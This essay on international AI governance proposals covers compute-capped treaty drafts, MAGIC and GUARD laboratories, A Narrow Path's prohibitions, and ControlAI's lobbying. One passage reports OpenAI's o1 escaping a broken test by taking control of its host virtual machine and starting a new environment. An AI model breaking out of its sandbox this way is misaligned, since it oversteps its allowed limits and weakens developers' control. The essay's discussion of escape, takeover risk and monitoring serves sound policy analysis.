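The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which Scholefield and colleagues call the first legally binding international treaty on the subject, is very different from the draft treaty. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Some governments adopted compute thresholds, but these were higher than the draft treaty's cap and triggered scrutiny without prohibiting anything. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models above 10^25 FLOP. In the United States, President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

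### The draft treaty

The treaty has 14 articles, two of which are in tension. Article II requires each member to ban the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, for both civilian and military purposes. By Epoch AI's estimate, this would have outlawed GPT-4, which already had paying users. The article also bans AGI and superintelligence, however little computation they need. Neither ban has an exception for MAGIC or any other laboratory.

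In Article VI, members promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating the institution. It would verify compliance, study how to control powerful AI and adjust the thresholds. It could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.

The ban would therefore come first, and the laboratory might never be created. The MAGIC paper pairs the two because the laboratory is how the world would eventually get advanced AI. If the talks under Article VI failed, the treaty would leave a prohibition without the body meant to decide when to end it. Even if the talks succeeded, the agency would have difficulty gathering evidence for that decision, since it could not train anything above the cap without first raising the cap for everyone. Article VI also gives the agency power only over the thresholds, which excludes the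 separate ban on AGI.

Still, this order has a political advantage, because states could agree to stop before settling some of the hardest questions about MAGIC, including who would run the laboratory, where it would be and who would have access to its research. But it also gives states less incentive to join. Members would give up their most advanced AI in return for a promise, in Article VII, to work together on sharing the benefits of safe systems.

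Enforcement is the treaty's weakest part. Under Article V, states would report their own large concentrations of chips. They would accept that outsiders must be able to verify these reports and detect secret sites, but the treaty again leaves the rules for independent inspection to later negotiation. Members would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. Other articles provide for emergency drills, a hotline between leaders and protection for whistleblowers.

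The treaty would enter into force once any two countries ratified it. That makes the treaty easy to start, but the first members would have to obey the cap while their competitors ignored it. The treaty also defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers mostly train with shorter numbers, which are faster to process, and could argue that those operations do not count toward the cap.

### How fast the cap would have to fall

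Because developers keep learning to do more with less computation, a fixed cap would permit stronger models every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the treaty's cap would have to fall as follows to hold capability constant:

| Date | Cap (FLOP) | Chips needed to reach it in 29 days |
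|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 10^24 | 1,000 |
| Late 2024 | 3.3×10^23 | 333 |
| Late 2026 | 3.7×10^22 | 37 |
| Late 2028 | 4.1×10^21 | 4 |
| Early 2030 | 10^21 | 1 |

If governments had adopted the cap in 2023 and left it unchanged, a developer could now legally train a model as capable as one that took 2.7×10^25 FLOP in late 2023, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4. The cap might have slowed the progress in training methods that makes this possible, since developers test new methods partly in large training runs. But progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of progress.

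Miotti and Wasil expected the thresholds to fall, and Article III requires a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold. But the treaty has no schedule for lowering it, and countries with large AI industries would have reason to resist each cut. A falling cap would also eventually cover equipment that individuals own. The treaty defines "algorithmic improvement" but does not restrict it.

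### Two alternatives from 2025

One response to these difficulties is to use computation only as a filter. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that a threshold should pick out potentially risky models for closer examination, which would then inform precautions. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends this use, arguing that regulators cannot test every model and that alternatives such as the number of users or the money spent are even less closely related to performance. Errors also do less harm with a filter than with a ban, because a harmless model above the threshold only gets an unnecessary test. But a filter depends on evaluators recognising a dangerous model in time, which Miotti and Wasil doubted they could do.

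Scholefield and colleagues build a treaty around this approach. National AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold. They would evaluate models above it during training, and governments would have to pause any model the institutes judged unacceptably risky. Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much computation each used, while authorities would check customs data, financial records and electricity consumption for undeclared activity. An international body might carry out inspections. The treaty would not exempt an international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues use institutions that already exist, but they acknowledge that evaluation is an immature science, and their treaty relies on it for its most important decision, whether to pause a model.

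Scher and colleagues keep the ban and try to make it enforceable. Their draft also prohibits new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, but by late 2025 algorithmic progress had made that limit about nine times more permissive than in 2023. The limit was still below the compute used to train some open models of the time, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 FLOP. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required navies to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have.

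Their draft fills several gaps in the 2023 treaty:

- People could go on using existing models, since many are freely available to download, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.
- Operations on 16-bit and shorter numbers count towards the limits.
- The head of the agreement's technical body could lower a threshold at once in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it.
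- Governments would restrict research into better training methods, so that the cap did not have to keep falling.

As a first step in verification, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to a declared site open to inspectors. Any run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. At the speed in the earlier example, an undeclared cluster of 16 chips would take almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. It would take only 67 days to reach 3.7×10^22 FLOP, the figure for late 2026 in the table above, so the limit on cluster size would also have to fall if research continued.

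| Proposal | Oversight starts | Ban starts | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, July 2023 | No figure | No figure | Advance registration, audits |
| Hausenloy and colleagues, October 2023 | No figure | 10^24, except for MAGIC | Cloud companies, mutual verification, export controls |
| Miotti and Wasil, November 2023 | 10^21 | 10^24 | Self-reporting, inspections still to be negotiated |
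| Scholefield and colleagues, March 2025 | Safety institutes decide | No fixed level | Model audits, cloud reports, inspections |
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | 10^22 | 10^24, or 10^23 for further training of existing models | Declared chip sites, American and Chinese inspectors |

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most convincing of these as a way to enforce a cap, but also by far the most intrusive. Governments would have to track the thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, of people able to do the forbidden research, through interviews and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but think the race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. They also admit that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign.

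Delay makes any cap on training less effective, because developers have also learned to improve a model's answers by using more computation when it runs. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would probably have been sufficient if governments had adopted it promptly. Once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, governments would also have to control its use, which the researchers expect to require even more invasive measures.

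## A Narrow Path and ControlAI's campaign for a ban

Miotti was still at Conjecture when he first proposed MAGIC in September 2023, but by November he was writing for ControlAI, which he still leads. ControlAI published its fullest plan, *A Narrow Path*, in October 2024, with Miotti as lead author. People connected with Conjecture released a parallel text, *The Compendium*, at about the same time. Chris Scammell, Conjecture's chief operating officer, was one of its principal authors, according to *The Narrow Path* (Wood, 2024), a set of questions and answers from a webinar on both documents.

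Miotti and his co-authors wanted a response to the risk of extinction that would work for at least 20 years and that no single country would have to impose on the rest. They divided it into three phases:

- **Phase 0, safety.** Countries immediately pass laws that prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.
- **Phase 1, stability.** International institutions keep those laws from collapsing under rivalry between states.
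- **Phase 2, flourishing.** Scientists learn to measure and predict intelligence, then build "transformative" AI, which could automate much human work but would remain under human control.

Miotti explained the 20-year figure in an interview for the Future of Life Institute Podcast, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He said that with a fixed number, planners have to check whether their measures would hold for that long. He also thought governments would need most of that time to build new institutions and lay the scientific foundations. The plan estimates that superintelligence could arrive in three to 15 years, so the laws of Phase 0 would have to work almost at once.

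### The national prohibitions

The 2023 draft treaty relied mainly on a compute cap. By 2024 Miotti considered computation a good proxy for capability but unsafe to rely on alone. Phase 0 therefore adds three rules about what AI systems do. No AI may improve another AI, no AI may be able to break out of the environment its developers put it in, and developers must be able to say in advance what a system can and cannot do. Large models would also need a licence.

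The rule against AI improving AI protects the plan's other rules, because systems that improve one another at machine speed could soon exceed any limit. To avoid restricting ordinary programming, the plan applies the rule only to "found systems", which programmers find through mathematical optimisation rather than write line by line, such as the models behind ChatGPT. One found system may not improve another. People could still improve AI themselves, and handwritten code could still optimise other handwritten code. In the interview, Miotti said the rule would stop OpenAI from using GPT-4 to help considerably with GPT-5, but would let Nvidia design chips with AI. He would leave the cases in between to the courts.

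A commenter on the online summary of *A Narrow Path* thought this rule would be either too unpopular for governments to adopt or, if they softened it, too weak to matter. The authors replied that the definition of "found systems" excludes most software. The response was that the definition still covers nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT.

The objection overstates how much the rule would restrict ordinary users, who could still use ChatGPT for almost anything except building other AI. But that exception would restrict the companies considerably. Miotti acknowledged in 2024 that Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their models to speed up work on the next ones, and by 2026 he was accusing the leading companies of cutting people out of AI development. The rule has become more important to his argument and much harder for the companies to obey.

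His example for the second rule was a test of OpenAI's o1 model, reported in September 2024. The model had to solve a computer security puzzle that was broken. It gained control of the virtual machine that hosted the puzzle, started a new environment and solved the puzzle there. It never left the server, but it got past one barrier. The interviewer pointed out that companies have their own reasons to prevent this. Miotti answered that a system with free access to everything is also more useful in the short term, so he wants the law to require developers to show that their models cannot escape.

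The third rule would require what the MAGIC paper called "bounded" systems. Miotti compares it with bridge design, where engineers calculate how much traffic a bridge can bear before building it. Predicting the limits is fairly easy for a narrow system such as AlphaFold. A general system would need other evidence. For example, a developer worried about chemical weapons might show that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not derived any from its other data. The second point is harder to show, and nobody has a reliable method for doing so.

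### Data centres and better algorithms

The plan also limits the total computing power of each data centre, so that inspectors can calculate a "breakout time". The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means how long a state would need to make a bomb after deciding to break the rules. For AI, it is the time a data centre would need to complete a forbidden training run:

breakout time = computation needed ÷ useful operations per second

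If the limit were 2,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing 4×10^14 useful operations a second, together they would do 10^18 a second. A run of 10^26 FLOP would then take 10^8 seconds, or just over three years. Inspectors could find the cheating long before the run finished, unless the operator smuggled in more chips.

Better algorithms shorten this time. After two years of the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assume, the same data centre could produce an equally capable model in about four months. Another commenter on *A Narrow Path* considered this the plan's main weakness, because rules for large data centres do little to stop people from finding better algorithms.

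The ban on AI improving AI would slow such discoveries, but human researchers would keep making them. Miotti's other safeguard compares AI with people who do paid remote work. If a system outperformed them, regulators would treat it as if it had crossed a compute threshold, however little computation its developer had used. This would also cover models that gain their ability from extra computation when they run.

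The test has two drawbacks. Regulators can apply it only to a finished model, which is the objection Miotti raised to other kinds of testing. The test is also hard to reconcile with his promise that most labour could be automated during the 20 years without superintelligence. A collection of narrow systems might automate that much labour without triggering the test, but a general system that could replace remote workers would trigger it by definition.

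Developers might also spread one training run across many sites. Miotti replied that slow connections between distant chips make this inefficient, and that countries could sanction others that allowed it. His first point depends on the technology staying as it is.

### International institutions and the problem of China

Phase 1 would create an International AI Safety Commission modelled on the IAEA. The commission would track computing power and check that each country enforced the prohibitions. Countries would also monitor one another. Miotti hoped chips would eventually contain mechanisms to confirm that a training run had a valid licence, but he did not think governments needed to wait for them. Inspectors can visit data centres, which are large and use a great deal of electricity.

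The system would also restrict the publication of powerful models' weights. Some people fear that such controls lead to global surveillance. Miotti argues that allowing publication would lead to it faster, since governments would have to watch far more people once dangerous AI was in every home. His argument is persuasive if dangerous systems still need large data centres, but much less so once they can run on ordinary equipment.

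An Executive Board similar to the UN Security Council would sit at the top, with permanent seats and vetoes for the major states. A participant in the webinar that Wood chaired objected that a veto had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Robert Whitfield, who chairs the trustees of the One World Trust, replied that states could agree much sooner if they kept their vetoes. He suggested an initial treaty for Phase 0 and a stronger one later. Keeping the vetoes would make a treaty easier to sign, but the first version would be weakest against the countries best able to build superintelligence.

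China is the hardest case. The plan relies on national regulators that are largely independent of politicians and can close laboratories, revoke licences and prosecute staff. In a one-party state, an agency cannot easily use such powers against a company that the leadership favours. Local officials, who gain from growth and investment, may protect an AI company in their region even when Beijing wants the rules enforced. Something similar happened with air pollution after 2013, when authorities in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. Enforcement improved once the central government sent its own inspectors.

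China's civil nuclear industry suggests a better model. Its regulators work within ministries led by the Communist Party, and the IAEA also carries out inspections. A treaty could therefore require competent staff and outside verification instead of political independence. But the commission that would verify compliance would not exist until Phase 1, so national agencies would have to enforce the urgent prohibitions of Phase 0. China would also have less reason to comply as its chip industry improved and it relied less on foreign suppliers. The United States already has a similar incentive not to comply, because it leads in both chips and models.

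### GUARD and MAGIC

Phase 1 also includes a laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). Miotti describes it as a CERN for AI. It would operate under strict security, do more advanced research than private companies could legally do, and share the benefits with countries that signed the treaty.

In the interview, Miotti introduced GUARD when asked why a country like Nigeria would join, since a poor country might expect to grow faster by ignoring the rules. He replied that it would face the same risk of extinction as everyone else, and that GUARD would offer it something in return for cooperating. The laboratory would also give ambitious states an alternative to racing on their own.

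| | MAGIC (2023) | GUARD (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Develop advanced AI safely and share the benefits | Do the riskiest useful research and share the benefits |
| Development elsewhere | Illegal above 10^24 FLOP | Companies could build licensed systems below GUARD's level |
| Membership | Open to every country | Countries that sign the treaty |
| Access | Limited group for sensitive research; remote use of computing power in some versions | Results for signatories, some for their governments only |
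| Monitoring | Members verify one another | A separate commission, plus mutual monitoring |
| More capable systems | Allowed in steps, after proof of safety | Transformative AI, but no superintelligence for at least 20 years |

GUARD closely resembles MAGIC, and Miotti helped write both proposals. Both include an exclusive right to do the most advanced work, heavy security and shared benefits. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists MAGIC among the proposals for a CERN for AI, the model that Miotti later chose for GUARD. Miotti never mentions MAGIC in the interview about GUARD, but the similarities are unlikely to be a coincidence because he worked on both. The link between MAGIC and the 2023 treaty is better documented, since Miotti and Wasil cite the MAGIC paper there as a proposal for an organisation to oversee a moratorium.

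The main change is that the laboratory is no longer the central institution. The compute cap in the earlier plan existed to protect MAGIC's monopoly. GUARD is one part of a system meant to prevent superintelligence, and it comes after the national bans.

Miotti is also somewhat clearer about what a proof of safety would involve. He points to formal verification, in which engineers state precisely what a program must do and then prove mathematically that it does. Engineers have used it for some military helicopter and nuclear software. With AI, he would begin by proving properties of the most important components under stated assumptions, such as a fixed amount of computation and no internet access. This is a real research programme, but the people who wrote the helicopter software knew what each part was for, which gave them a starting point that a found system doesn't offer.

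GUARD would not remove the danger of misuse either. A very powerful successor to AlphaFold might obey its users perfectly and still help one of them design a pathogen. Miotti accepts this, which is why GUARD would give some results only to governments. That makes the promised reward less certain for Nigeria, since a laboratory can always cite security to withhold something valuable.

### When a ban should end

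*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper from July 2026, examines how an agreement like the one in this 20-year plan could end. Finke looked at earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that set out specific conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse because it had achieved its goal. Their exit terms mostly deal with a country that wants to leave early.

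A good condition for relaxing the limits should reflect the actual risk, even when companies with money at stake try to satisfy it only on paper. It should also be easy to verify and leave states enough sovereignty that they do not prefer to cheat. These aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify but does not measure safety. Developers who expected the limits to expire could spend the time preparing to scale up, and lobbyists would know when to apply pressure.

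Finke also considers a council of experts that would decide when development had become safe. Governments would be reluctant to hand it that decision, because they might disagree with its judgement or weigh unemployment against extinction differently. They might more easily accept a council that only judged whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems agreed in advance, such as how to prove that an AI meets its safety requirements.

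A treaty with no end date would avoid these choices, but under international law it could end only if every party agreed, with narrow exceptions. So a single government could keep the limits in place after the danger had passed.

Finke recommends combining limits that last for a fixed period with a new organisation, founded at the start, that would use that time to work out the conditions for relaxing them. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

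*A Narrow Path* has some of the same features: a fixed period, new institutions and a research programme to make later development safe. But Miotti treats the 20 years largely as a planning target, and he agreed when the interviewer suggested that the ban should last until the problems were solved. Finke's scheme would put that principle into practice by giving somebody the authority to decide whether the ban should continue. Its four-month exit is harder to reconcile with Miotti's aims, because a government that believed it was close to superintelligence could leave when the ban mattered most.

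### Lobbying legislators

ControlAI began systematically approaching British politicians in late 2024 and set out its method in March 2025 as the Direct Institutional Plan. Staff brief legislators individually about extinction risk and ask them to publicly support binding regulation. ControlAI also gives members of the public tools for contacting politicians and journalists.

ControlAI (2026) reported that it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. It says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. By 5 May, 125 British politicians had signed its campaign statement, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an outside evaluation that used the group's data. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures.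 Roughly 7% of the House of Commons had signed, a notable result for a small organisation that relied almost entirely on unsolicited approaches.

These signatures are weaker evidence of support for a ban than they may appear. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Britain warns that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, but asks only for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A politician could sign it while favouring nothing stricter than compulsory testing. The Canadian version, however, calls for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence. In June, Miotti counted more than 150 supporters across the two countries and described their demand as binding limits "up to a ban".

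Legislation tests support more directly. ControlAI drafted an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British Parliament. It is a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law because it gets so little parliamentary time, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes. In the House of Lords, Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP, has led the campaign, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

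In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The letter had fewer signatures than the campaign statement, but it is a better measure of support for prohibition.

That same month, US Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

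Campaigners also cite public opinion, and ControlAI has commissioned polls from YouGov. Finke considers public support for limiting AI development plausible in the United States and Britain, but finds little data for most other countries. Several of those countries, including China, would have to agree to a treaty. Polls also don't reliably show how people would react to a ban's drawbacks, such as slower medical research or more expensive AI services, unless the questions mention them.

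### From a laboratory to a prohibition

Miotti's 2026 articles are simpler than his earlier plans. *We are closer to AI extinction than we think*, published in Britain's *Spectator*, uses the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit security flaws by itself, to argue that AI systems have become threats in their own right. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published in September, urges governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

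Miotti (2026) gives the fullest statement of his current position in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in the magazine *Persuasion* in June. He calls an international prohibition "the only solution". He proposes that the United States ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate a treaty under which countries verify one another's compliance. Members would use export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation against anyone who tried to build it. He thinks they could detect an attempt because advanced chips come from very few companies and large data centres are visible to satellites.

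The article does not propose a joint laboratory. ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, also presents prohibition as the way to prevent extinction. Miotti has not publicly renounced GUARD, but he now campaigns for the ban without it.

This makes the proposal easier to explain, and removes the objection that a privileged laboratory could lose control of its own AI. It also removes the reward for joining. Miotti appeals instead to self-interest, arguing that no country benefits if anyone, including itself, builds an AI that could overpower every government. That should be enough for a government that shares his view of the danger, but a government that expects to control superintelligence would see the treaty as giving up a decisive advantage, and the article offers it nothing in exchange.

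The target of the ban has also become less precise. The 2023 treaty included a compute cap that inspectors could measure, but the *Persuasion* article describes superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than people, fully autonomous and able to overpower national security institutions. It would be unsafe to wait for a system to demonstrate those abilities before ruling it illegal, so a treaty would still need a measurable limit well below them. Miotti warns that the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor within a few years, which leaves governments little time to agree on a limit.
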